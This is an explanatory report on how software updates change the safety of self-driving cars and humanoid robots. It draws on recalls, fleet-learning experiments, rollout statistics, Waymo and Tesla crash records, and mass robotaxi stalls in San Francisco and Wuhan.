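Tesla's FSD Beta 10.3 shows how such a fault can reach the road. Before its release, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, posted that internal testers had found a regression in some left turns at traffic lights and that the company was working on a fix. Tesla sent the update to drivers in its test programme on 23 October 2021. Soon afterwards, drivers reported false collision warnings, and some cars braked for no reason.

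In recall report 21V-846, Tesla traced the fault to a communication breakdown between the driving computer's two chips, which could occur when a parked car left a standby mode. Neural networks on one chip then ran less consistently and gave wrong velocities for other vehicles, which set off the warnings and the automatic emergency brake. Tesla returned cars to the previous version, began sending out a corrected one on 25 October and recalled 11,704 vehicles. It knew of no crashes or injuries.

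Internal testing had caught a regression in how the car drove, but it missed a fault that depended on what the car had been doing while parked. That fault made the emergency brake, which is meant to protect people from the driver's mistakes, a hazard. The release also introduced driving profiles, so one update changed behaviour through both settings and surrounding code.

An update can change how a vehicle behaves even if the vehicle has no learned driving policy. In October 2025, Jeep sent owners of the Wrangler 4xe, a plug-in hybrid, an update for its telematics, the equipment that connects the car to the maker's network. Ars Technica reported that some cars then lost power while being driven, in a few cases at highway speed, by the owners' accounts. Jeep withdrew the update, advised owners who had installed it to avoid the hybrid and electric modes, and released a fix within days. The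 cars had started and driven normally after the installation, so an automatic rollback that depends on start-up checks would have left the faulty software in place.

No comparable case involving a humanoid appears to be on public record. That is weak evidence of safety, because there are far fewer humanoids than cars, and many humanoids run programs their owners wrote. If one of those robots fell over after an update, only its owner and its maker might hear of it.

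### Fleets that learn while they work

Carmakers usually collect data, retrain and release in separate stages. In the fastest fleet learning, these stages overlap, and robots get new weights while still collecting data for the next set. Three experiments with AgiBot's two-armed robots show how this works. *SOP* (2026), short for "scalable online post-training", describes the earliest experiment, and Wang and colleagues built on its system.

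| | *SOP* | Wang and colleagues | *Learning from Fleet Experience* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest robot fleet | 10 | 16 | 96 |
| Work | Restocking, laundry, box assembly | Four restocking tasks; tea, juice, cocktails, shoe packing | Flowers, clothes, phone charging, stool assembly, phone packaging |
| Policies | One for all tasks | One for all tasks | One per task |
| Human part in fleet learning | Takes over before failures | Takes over when needed; labels outcomes | Labels outcomes; resets the scene |
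| Final result | 94%, 96% and 98% success | Average score 0.95 | 93.3% to 99.2% success |

In *SOP*, four robots restocked shelves, three folded laundry and three assembled boxes, for three hours in all. Each robot uploaded its recordings after every attempt. A central server drew training examples equally from the three tasks and mixed the new recordings with older demonstrations, which always made up at least a fifth of the examples for each task. The server's updated weights reached the robots within seconds or tens of seconds, and the robots switched to them only at safe moments, such as between attempts.

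Makers want robots to learn on the job because it improves them quickly. For a model trained on half of the available demonstrations, another 80 hours of human demonstrations raised the success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%. Three hours of learning on the job raised a similar model's rate from 57.1% to 80%. Learning was also faster with more robots. In the restocking work, one robot took 173.6 minutes to reach 80% success, and four took 71.7 minutes.

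Wang and colleagues replaced imitation with reinforcement learning, so that the policy could also learn from failed attempts. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Engineers train the policy on human demonstrations and keep a frozen copy as a reference.
2. They train a critic, a network that estimates how much an action improves the prospect of success, on stored recordings. These include failures and sessions in which people explored how things go wrong. An attempt earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it doesn't.
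3. The robots work with the current policy, and a person takes over when an attempt needs correcting.
4. A central server mixes old and new recordings, updates the critic, and shifts the policy towards actions that the critic rates highly.
5. After every 50 training steps, the server sends the new weights to all the robots, which carry on from step 3.

The critic has to learn from a single score at the end of a job that takes three to five minutes. It does this by working backwards. Its target for a short run of H movements is

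y = r + γᴴ q(s′),

where r is any reward earned during the run, γ discounts later rewards, and q(s′) is the value of the situation s′ in which the run ends. The same situation may have led to success on one robot and failure on another. The system therefore keeps a spread of estimates and picks a point in it for q, choosing a lower point when the estimates disagree more. This makes it cautious about claims of success. It doesn't make the robot cautious about people.

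The policy then moves towards

π*(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/λ),

in which π_ref is the frozen reference, Q is the critic's rating and λ sets how far the critic can pull the policy away from the reference. Suppose the critic rates one action 0.2 higher than another. With λ at 1, that multiplies the odds in its favour by about 1.2, and with λ at 0.1 by about 7.4. An action that the demonstrators almost never took stays unlikely unless the critic rates it much higher than the alternatives. This limits how far one round of learning can change the robot, but the limit protects good and bad habits equally.

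After four hours, or about 60 hours of robot time, the average score had risen from 0.76 to 0.95. This average combines two kinds of score. The four restocking tasks have a true success rate, but for the longer jobs, trained evaluators gave each step 1, 0.5 or 0 and averaged the steps. A robot that always failed one step of an eight-step job and completed the rest would score 0.875 without ever finishing the job properly. The 0.95 average is therefore not a 95% success rate, and the tea score of 0.89 doesn't mean that 89% of the teas were made correctly.

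*Learning from Fleet Experience* presents a method, Collective Experience Learning, for improving a policy without a person taking over from the robot. The policy has already been trained on demonstrations and human corrections. The robots then work alone, and an operator marks each attempt as a success or a failure. After a failure, the system takes a clip of up to three seconds that ends about a third of a second before the attempt did. It finds the ten most similar stretches in the fleet's successful attempts and trains the policy on them more often. A robot that drops a charger can then learn from another robot that placed one correctly from almost the same position.

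The researchers tested the resulting policy on two robots that had supplied no training data, with 120 attempts per task. Average success over the five tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. Success at phone packaging, the task with 96 robots, rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. Two robots of the same model offer little variety, but the results show that the policy had learned more than the quirks of the machines it trained on.

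The less successful runs are just as informative about updates. With only eight robots, learning left the policy worse than its starting point at both stool assembly and phone packaging. The researchers suggest that a small fleet's successes covered too few of the situations in which the policy failed. They also varied the method on phone packaging with 16 robots:

| Version of the update method | Success after learning (79.2% before) |
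|---|---|
| Full method | 86.7% |
| Without the search for similar successes | 64.2% |
| Without the second of context on each side of a match | 57.5% |
| Older priorities fade faster | 70.8% |
| Older priorities fade more slowly | 82.5% |
| New weights every 100 steps instead of 500 | 75.0% |
| New weights every 1,500 steps | 80.0% |

Four of the six altered versions ended with a lower success rate than the policy they started from. With 120 attempts each, chance could explain the drops to 75.0% and perhaps 70.8%, but hardly the two larger drops. In every version the policy imitated only successful attempts, yet it could still get worse at the task it was practising. Whether learning from experience helps depends heavily on settings of the update method that nobody outside the maker would see.

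### What the fleets measured about safety

The main results of all three experiments cover task success, and two also cover speed, but none include collisions, excessive force or near misses. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method "does not explicitly model execution safety". Operators monitored safety during the 96-robot run, but the results don't include how often they had to intervene for safety reasons. People were present in every experiment, so the results can't show what the robots would have done without them.

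The scoring could even work against safe behaviour. An attempt that ends with the shoes in the box scores 1 whether or not the arm brushed past somebody's face. If the robot stops because a hand has come too close, the attempt may run out of time and count as a failure. Collective Experience Learning never imitates the actions in failed attempts, so it would not train the policy to make that stop. Wang and colleagues report that their robots became 23.75 seconds faster on the long jobs, and suggest that the critic reduced hesitations and retries. Most hesitations probably waste time, but some may have given a person the chance to move away, and the scoring does not distinguish between the two.

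Forgetting also went largely unmeasured. *SOP* presents its policy as remaining general, but its main results cover only the kinds of work the robots had just trained on. The policy's original training also included hanging items up, which the restocking tests didn't cover. The paper lists learning new skills without catastrophic forgetting as an open question. In the 96-robot experiment, the later training data left out the initial demonstrations, and new successes replaced older ones, so an unusual situation from the morning could be gone from the data by evening.

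The idea of a release also fits these fleets poorly. The training loops in *SOP* and in Wang and colleagues' work send new weights from the server straight to the robots, without a separate safety test. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, robots may run different versions at the same time. The system records which version produced each action, and without that record nobody could later work out which policy had moved the arm.

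### A formal account of a robot that keeps changing

Nguyen and colleagues offer a way to describe such a robot that doesn't depend on a version number. After k updates, its state is

s_k = (π_k, Φ_k, M_k, W_k, B_k).

Here π is the policy and Φ is perception, which turns sensor readings into an estimate of the surroundings. M is memory, including stored skills and any learned model of how the world behaves. W is the workflow that splits a job into steps, and B is the body as the software represents it, such as the calibration of a wrist or the wear in a knee. An update operator E uses the robot's experience e_k to produce the next state:

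s_{k+1} = E(s_k, e_k, m_k).

The last term, m_k, stands for the settings of the update method, which a slower process can revise. It has its own symbol because changing these settings alone turned an improvement into a loss in the phone-packaging results.

The description separates two loops. In the fast loop, which lasts milliseconds to seconds, the robot acts while its state stays fixed. In the slow loop, which takes hours to months, the operator changes the state. The robot's lifetime objective adds up the useful work done between updates and subtracts two penalties, one for changing faster than anyone can verify and one for losing skills. The weights on these penalties set the balance between learning and stability. A separate condition requires every state to stay within a safe region.

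The survey's main addition to earlier accounts, which dealt with software agents, is the body. A humanoid whose knee has worn loose may move differently with the same policy, and updates that don't suit the worn knee can pass tests in a simulation that still models the unworn one. However, the scheme has no obvious place for the ordinary code that carries data between the parts, which is where the fault in FSD Beta 10.3 lay.

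The survey proposes four measures to follow a robot through its updates:

- **Adaptation rate**, η = 1/Δ, where Δ is the number of updates the robot needs after a change to get back to nearly its earlier performance.
- **Forgetting rate**, φ, which takes each skill's best score so far, subtracts its present score, and averages the result over all skills.
- **Transient cost**, A, the performance lost along the way, added up until the robot has recovered.
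- **Safety-regression rate**, σ, the share of updates at which the robot is outside its permitted region.

Suppose a kitchen humanoid scores 0.90 before somebody replaces its gripper. Its score immediately drops to 0.50, then rises to 0.70, 0.80 and 0.88 over the next three updates. If recovery means getting within 5% of the old score, the robot must reach 0.855, which it does at the third update. Its adaptation rate is therefore 1/3, and its transient cost is 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.72. A second robot that dropped to 0.10 but recovered in the same number of updates would have the same adaptation rate and a higher transient cost.

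Now suppose that the first robot's score for opening doors is still at its best, but its score for carrying trays has fallen from a best of 0.90 to 0.84, and its score for stopping when a person reaches in has fallen from a best of 0.98 to 0.80. The forgetting rate is (0 + 0.06 + 0.18)/3 = 0.08. This measure improves on the pass rate in the 1,000-scene example because progress on one skill can't cancel a loss on another. Each term compares a skill with its own best score and is never negative. But the measure still averages over skills. With 27 more skills, all unchanged, the forgetting rate would be only 0.008, even though the loss in stopping would be just as large.

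The safety-regression rate is meant to detect that loss. As printed, its formula checks each state against the permitted region defined by that same state. The survey's update procedure instead checks the next state against the region defined by the current one, which makes more sense. Either way, the rate counts violations but ignores how serious they are and how long they last. If each state lasts for one update, a robot that is slightly too fast for an hour counts the same as one that can no longer stop for people for a month.

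None of the three fleet experiments reports these four measures. *SOP*'s time to reach 80% success comes closest to an adaptation rate, although it measures initial learning rather than recovery from a change. Nguyen and colleagues found no benchmark that tests whether a humanoid can improve from its own experience while both its surroundings and its body change. They also know of no humanoid system that explicitly prevents an update from making protected safety skills worse.

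Somebody would first have to decide which skills to protect. If the maker's list includes stopping for a person but not letting go of a caught sleeve, a robot that forgets how to let go can still have a safety-regression rate of zero.

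## How much can testing and operating records show about a new version?

Makers learn about a release from the tests they run before most of the fleet has it, and from records of what the fleet does afterwards. The records also cover situations that engineers didn't think to test. However, serious crashes are so rare that a maker may replace a release long before there is enough data to estimate how often they occur with that version.

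*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical update to the firmware, or built-in software, of a robot's camera. The robot still completes 96% of its tasks after the update, but its 99th-percentile latency, the delay that only the slowest 1% of its responses exceed, rises from 72 to 128 milliseconds, past its deadline of 100. If the robot makes ten decisions a second, at least 360 an hour now come too late. An arm moving at one metre per second travels 12.8 cm in 128 milliseconds, compared with 7.2 cm in 72. Task success may not change at all, because a box on a shelf stays still during the delay, but a person's hand may move.

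### Tests before release

A regression suite is a fixed set of situations that each new release must handle correctly. Engineers can add every known failure to it, so it is the best protection against an old fault coming back. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) calls for regression tests whenever a robot's model weights or skills change. It also distinguishes the time a model takes to compute from the age of the observation it works on. In the firmware example, a suite that feeds stored images to the network and times the calculation could miss the fault, because a slower camera makes the observation older without making the calculation longer.

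A perfect test score is also limited evidence. If a release passes 3,000 randomly chosen scenes that it never saw in training, engineers can be 95% confident that it fails fewer than one in 1,000 scenes of the same kind. That estimate doesn't cover other kinds of failure, such as the one in FSD Beta 10.3, when cars' chips lost contact with each other after standby.

When engineers replay a recording, the other road users repeat what they did on the day. If the new release brakes earlier than the old one, the recorded truck behind it doesn't react. A simulator can calculate a response for the truck and produce thousands of dangerous variants of the scene without putting anyone at risk. But the simulated truck behaves as its programmers expected trucks to behave. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety methods for robots, says that simulation in general is only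 as good as its model and assumptions.

Simulating crashes that people caused is a poor way to find mistakes that only software makes. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software in simulation. They report that the software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. But a sober human driver who kept to the speed limit would presumably have avoided many of these crashes too.

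In silent running, also called shadow mode, the new release runs alongside the old release on a working machine. Both receive live sensor data, but only the old release controls the machine, and engineers compare the two sets of decisions. Because silent running uses real hardware in real surroundings, it can reveal timing faults that a simulator leaves out. But it can't show what would have happened if the new release had been in control. If the new release would have changed lanes and the old one kept its lane, the recording doesn't show how traffic would have reacted to the lane change. Firmware is harder to test this way because a camera normally runs one version at a time, so if new firmware delays the images, the old policy receives them late as well.

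On a closed track, the new release controls a machine with real tyres, brakes and sensors, and engineers can push a dummy into the car's path to see whether it stops in time. But staff have to set up every scene, so they can try far fewer than in simulation. A track test of police hand signals would probably have missed the fault behind Waymo's May collision unless someone had thought to have cross-traffic hide the officer.

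### What a small rollout can catch

To address the firmware problem, Yang and colleagues propose running the update silently, then releasing it to a few machines, comparing it with the old version and rolling it back if necessary. The limited release can expose the update to situations in ordinary use that no engineer planned, but a rare fault will usually not show up in so few machines.

Suppose an update to a taxi fleet introduces a fault that occurs at random, on average once per million miles. The chance that it occurs at least once in n miles is 1 − e^(−n/1,000,000). If each car drives 150 miles a day, the chances are as follows.

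| Cars with the update | Miles in a week | Expected appearances | Chance of at least one | Days needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 42,000 | 0.042 | 4% | 500 |
| 400 | 420,000 | 0.42 | 34% | 50 |
| 4,000 | 4,200,000 | 4.2 | 98.5% | 5 |

A maker that tried the update on 40 cars for a week and then sent it to 4,000 would probably see no cases of the fault in the first week and about four in the second. The clean first week would be weak evidence that the fault was absent, since even with the fault present there was a 96% chance of seeing no cases. Small rollouts are much better at catching common faults. A fault that appeared once every 5,000 miles would show up about eight times on the 40 cars in that week.

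This assumes that somebody recognises the fault when it appears. If the fault only makes crashes more likely, the maker has to notice a change in the crash rate, which takes longer. Waymo's cars are in about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever is at fault. For a fleet of 4,000 cars driving 4.2 million miles a week, that is 2.8 crashes a week. A release that doubled the rate would raise that to 5.6, but even with the old release, chance alone would produce a week with six or more about once in 15 weeks. The whole fleet could therefore run a release that was twice as dangerous for a week without the count looking unusual. Engineers can watch more common events, such as hard braking, but they have to assume that these rise and fall with injuries.

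Miles in one place also can't replace miles in another. Forty cars that spend July in Phoenix won't meet ice, however far they drive.

### How many miles a fatality claim needs

Deaths are rarer still. If deaths occur at a rate of r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives r ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The American road death rate has recently been about 1.2 per 100 million miles. To show that a release is below that rate, a fleet would have to drive

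n = 3 ÷ (1.2 / 100,000,000) = 250 million miles

on that release without a death.

Waymo says its cars drive over 4 million miles a week, so it would need about 60 weeks with every car on the same release to gather enough miles on that release. But between June and November 2026, it sent its whole fleet at least two updates for recalls alone.

A release that was much safer than human drivers could still fail this test. If its true rate were 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles, half the American figure, the fleet would average 1.5 deaths in 250 million miles, and the chance of none would be only 22%. A single death raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, so the fleet would then need almost 400 million miles to pass.

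Pooling all of Waymo's releases doesn't solve the problem. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, slightly more than the 250 million required, but they had been involved in at least one death. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that a motorcyclist died in September 2025 after running into the back of a Waymo car, falling onto the road and being hit by another car. The Waymo car may have done nothing wrong, but counting that death puts the upper bound on the death rate at about 1.7 per 100 million miles. Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on fatalities.

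### The safety case

Makers cannot drive hundreds of millions of miles on every release, so they have to argue from other evidence. A safety case is a structured argument that a release is safe enough for a particular use. The maker divides that claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. For a driverless taxi, one claim might be that the car stops for people in the road, with track tests and simulations as evidence. Another might be that it pulls over safely when a sensor fails.

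Waymo's overall claim is an "absence of unreasonable risk". The company checks each candidate release against acceptance criteria for the vehicle, its driving and the surrounding operations, and uses its safety case to explain why meeting them is enough to support that claim.

A safety case can expose missing evidence, though it doesn't detect faults by itself. If the case for the firmware update claimed that the robot always responds in time, a reviewer could ask for the latency figures, which a 96% success rate doesn't provide. The weak point is the list of hazards, since nobody will ask for evidence about a danger that isn't on it. Waymo says every release goes through its approval process. If so, Waymo approved the software that drove into freeway work zones in April and May 2026, either because it missed the hazard or because it judged the risk acceptable.

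An update can also make part of the case obsolete. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against assuming that evidence for one configuration still holds after a material change. Engineers can usually tell which evidence a new map or a lower speed limit affects, but this is much harder with a retrained network, because any of its behaviour may have changed.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

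Waymo publishes the most detailed crash record of any driverless fleet. The latest figures cover 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

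The percentages work out to about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. The largest reduction in injury crashes was at intersections, where Waymo had 15 compared with an expected 404. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear injury crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169, and these now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

The method comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. They take Waymo's crashes from the reports it must file with the federal government, and human crashes from police records in the same areas. They leave out freeways and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human injury figure to account for the roughly 32% of injury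 crashes that people don't report to the police. This correction uses a national estimate that may not fit every city, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal crash records from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and cases with the automation switched off. That left 736 crashes across several companies. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of the crashes met this standard, including 64 that involved driverless Waymo cars.

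IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that, over about 50 million miles, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower. The result varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that San Francisco's figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police. Teoh and colleagues' judgements were subjective, and they expect the method to become unsustainable as fleets grow. Still, two teams that used different methods to correct for human drivers' unreported crashes both found a large reduction, so an error in either correction is unlikely to explain it.

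Critics mostly dispute what the comparison means. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that the average human fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers. Waymo's advantage, on this view, could come largely from automatic emergency braking, which many new cars also have. A study by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, found that over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. This comparison accounts for old cars but not for drunk or distracted drivers. Waymo explains that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so it can't calculate a crash rate for them.

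Empty cars probably also lower Waymo's injury figures somewhat, because they have nobody inside to hurt. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the reportable crashes had no occupants, according to Auto Service World, and Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger, according to Hubbard. But crashes that set off an airbag fell by the same 82%, and a Waymo car's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is sitting there.

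Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate dashboards can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. The 2026 recalls support his point about unusual cases. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars entered work zones in the spring and closed lanes later in the year. Most of those events ended without a collision, so a crash count would have missed them even if it had covered freeways. The record is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets than average drivers do, but it gives almost no information about how they behave near freeway work zones or closed lanes.

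### Tesla's redacted reports

Tesla reported 207 crashes involving its driver-assistance systems in May 2026, its highest monthly total so far, according to Artvoice's *Tesla Autopilot Hits A Record 207 Crashes In A Single Month*. More cars now use the software over more miles, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean it has become more dangerous. Outsiders can't calculate a reliable crash rate because Tesla publishes no mileage for these systems that they can audit. Tesla also redacted the description of what happened in 99.9% of its 3,763 reports as confidential business information. Artvoice, a small outlet, adds that GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of theirs.

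TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two crashes from October 2025. One Tesla stopped on a freeway in Arizona and another on a freeway in Florida. Other vehicles hit them, and both drivers died. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) matches such crashes to Tesla's federal filings. The filings show that a driver-assistance system was active, but Tesla blacked out the crash narrative, the software version and whether the system was approved for that road.

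Readers can't tell whether the cars were using FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system. The cars may have braked for obstacles that weren't there. Or the drivers may have fallen asleep or become ill, and the software may have stopped the cars because nobody responded. Engineers would need to fix the cars' perception in the first case and make the software stop them somewhere safer in the second.

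*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that the public can't see the Dutch authorities' file on the system either. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) added three crashes to the list, again from redacted records. NHTSA, which is investigating how Tesla reports its crashes, can require the company to hand over information it withholds from the public.

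### Does any maker publish results by release?

Comparing the crash rates of two versions requires the number of crashes and miles driven on each, but no maker appears to publish its crash record by release. Waymo publishes miles by city but not by release, and Tesla withholds the version number. The federal crash database contains no mileage, and Waymo is the only driverless operator that supplies mileage voluntarily, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026).

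Waymo defends pooling miles from different software releases by arguing that splitting them would leave too few for a reliable result, and that researchers routinely pool different versions of safety features such as automatic braking. The first argument is correct for deaths and serious injuries, but less convincing for minor crashes and hard braking, which happen often enough to compare releases over a few weeks. Waymo could also publish how many miles it drove on each release, even if the crash rates for each had wide margins of error.

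The pooled record does support an indirect argument. If Waymo's approval process has passed many releases and the fleet that ran them has a good record, the next release to pass will probably be good too. Waymo makes this argument when it describes the crash data as a check on its safety case. The argument is reasonable for small changes on familiar streets, but much weaker when a release changes the car's behaviour substantially or takes it onto new kinds of road, because few of the past miles then resemble the next ones. The pooled record would also be slow to show the effect of a bad update. If a fleet had driven 200 million miles safely and an update then doubled its injury rate, the pooled rate would have risen by only about 2% after the next 4 million miles.

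### Humanoid injuries and missing hours

Humanoids have no comparable record to pool. A humanoid kicked a small child during a performance in China, Mint reports, without saying whether a person was controlling it. If an operator was steering it remotely, as other accounts suggest, the kick is little evidence about any learned policy. Another humanoid reportedly fell and then struck a man. Yang and colleagues report that a Unitree H1 lost control during testing in July 2025 and damaged equipment. Their survey also mentions a lawsuit in which Robert Gruendel, a former safety engineer at Figure AI, alleged that the company's robots could hit with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. The survey doesn't link any injury to this allegation.

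According to Mint, makers say they know of no case in which a humanoid has seriously hurt or killed someone. This may well be true, but the makers have an interest in saying so, and they may not hear of every accident in a customer's laboratory. Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that sells data services to robot makers, estimates that humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving vehicles in collecting and learning from failures. Koetsier (2026) reports this estimate in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* and adds that a polished demonstration shows only how a robot performs in ideal conditions.

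The missing number is exposure, the hours that robots spend moving near people, which shipment figures don't record. Suppose 20,000 humanoids had each worked near people for 100 hours without a serious injury. By the rule of three, the upper bound would be 1.5 serious injuries per million hours. If only 2,000 of them had done so while the rest stood in storage or behind barriers, the bound would be 15. For someone who works beside a robot for 2,000 hours a year, the yearly risk of serious injury would be up to 0.3% in the first case and up to 3% in the second.

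## What happens when one fault or one intruder reaches every machine?

One cause can stop many machines on the same day when they run the same release and depend on the same servers, maps and remote staff. Crash rates and the rule of three treat each mile or hour as a separate chance for something to go wrong, which is reasonable for burst tyres but a poor assumption for such machines.

### The same average, with a much worse day

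In a fleet of 4,000 cars, each with a 0.001 chance of stalling on any given day, an average of four cars stall per day. If the cars stall independently, the daily count stays close to four and reaches ten or more on only about three days a year. If every stall instead comes from one shared trigger, such as the failure of a server that all the cars need, all 4,000 cars stop on the same day about once every 1,000 days on average, and none stall on the other days.

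| | Independent stalls | One shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Average per day | 4 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 2 | 126 |
| Worst day to expect in about 1,000 | 11 or 12 cars | 4,000 cars |
| Time to clear that day's cars at 10 an hour | About an hour | 400 hours |

Real fleets fall between these extremes. Reliability engineers use β for the share of failures that come from a common cause. With β at 0.1, this fleet would have about 3.6 ordinary stalls a day and a total stop once in 10,000 days, or roughly 27 years. Until the first total stop, its records would look almost the same as those of a fleet with no shared fault.

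More cars don't make such a fault easier to find, because a day's driving by 4,000 cars tests 4,000 sets of tyres but tests the server they share only once. By the rule of three, the maker would need 3,000 days (more than eight years) without a total stop to be 95% confident that the trigger occurs less than once in 1,000 days.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights began to go dark around noon. Waymo (2026) described how its cars responded in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. Waymo designs them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and for the first few hours they did so without notable problems. Sometimes, however, a car sent a request for a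 remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to cross, and waited for an answer.

At about 3 p.m., Waymo began calling cars back because some of its own facilities had lost power. Around 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above their usual number. Answers took longer, and some cars stood still at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and announced this a little after 7 p.m., according to Mission Local (2025).

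KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43 cars. That can be enough while few cars need help, but a queue grows quickly once requests arrive faster than operators can answer them. For example, ten operators who take a minute per request can answer 600 an hour. If 660 requests arrive in an hour, 60 are still waiting at the end of it, and the next car to ask for help waits six minutes. If 1,200 arrive, the next car waits an hour.

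Stopped cars can then delay one another. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, points to images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, staff may have to release particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately. Smith also suggests that sorting requests poorly could make delays longer than a staff shortage alone would.

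Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, almost two for each of the 829 cars. KQED and San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA, both describe the figure as a number of cars rather than stops. Over 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the remaining 60 or so, somebody had to retrieve the car. The total includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, so it overstates the effect of dark signals. It also doesn't show how long the worst stops lasted, and Waymo's representatives declined to tell city supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

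According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The hotline was another shared resource that failed when the city needed it. A state law now requires operators to connect emergency crews to a person within 30 seconds.

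Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative told the commission in early January that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". Waymo initially claimed that the number of stops was confidential, then published it three weeks later.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment. The checks had worked in smaller outages. After the power cut, Waymo began sending all its cars an update that tells them about regional outages, so that they cross dark intersections more decisively. It also added an alarm that alerts staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out.

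Phil Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" and said it did not appear to be a software failure in the cars, according to Fortune (2025). This is mostly right, since it is sensible for a single car to wait briefly for confirmation. The trouble came when hundreds of cars did so at the same time and all relied on the same limited team. But the rule that made the cars wait was in the software, and Waymo changed the software to fix the problem.

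### Stalls in Wuhan and elsewhere

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis stopped on the streets and elevated roads of Wuhan, in central China. Some passengers were stuck for up to two hours, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m. and suspected a system failure, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Police knew of no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the taxis, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026).

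One passenger made more than a dozen calls over half an hour before he reached customer service, which asked him to stay in the car. After an hour he called the police, who found someone to drive the car to a safe place (Insurance Journal, *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers*, 2026). When City News Service asked about the stall, an Apollo Go representative claimed to know nothing about a widespread malfunction (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*).

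Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) attributes the stoppage to dependence on central cloud systems. That would explain why so many cars stopped at about the same time, but "system failure" could also mean a bad update or a fault in the cars' own computers. Baidu had over 1,000 cars in Wuhan, so many of them may have kept working. The Next Web (2026) argues that with remote staff, which it says Waymo has and Baidu's Wuhan fleet lacks, an outage inconveniences passengers instead of trapping them. The San Francisco power cut is evidence against relying on remote staff, because the cars there were waiting for them.

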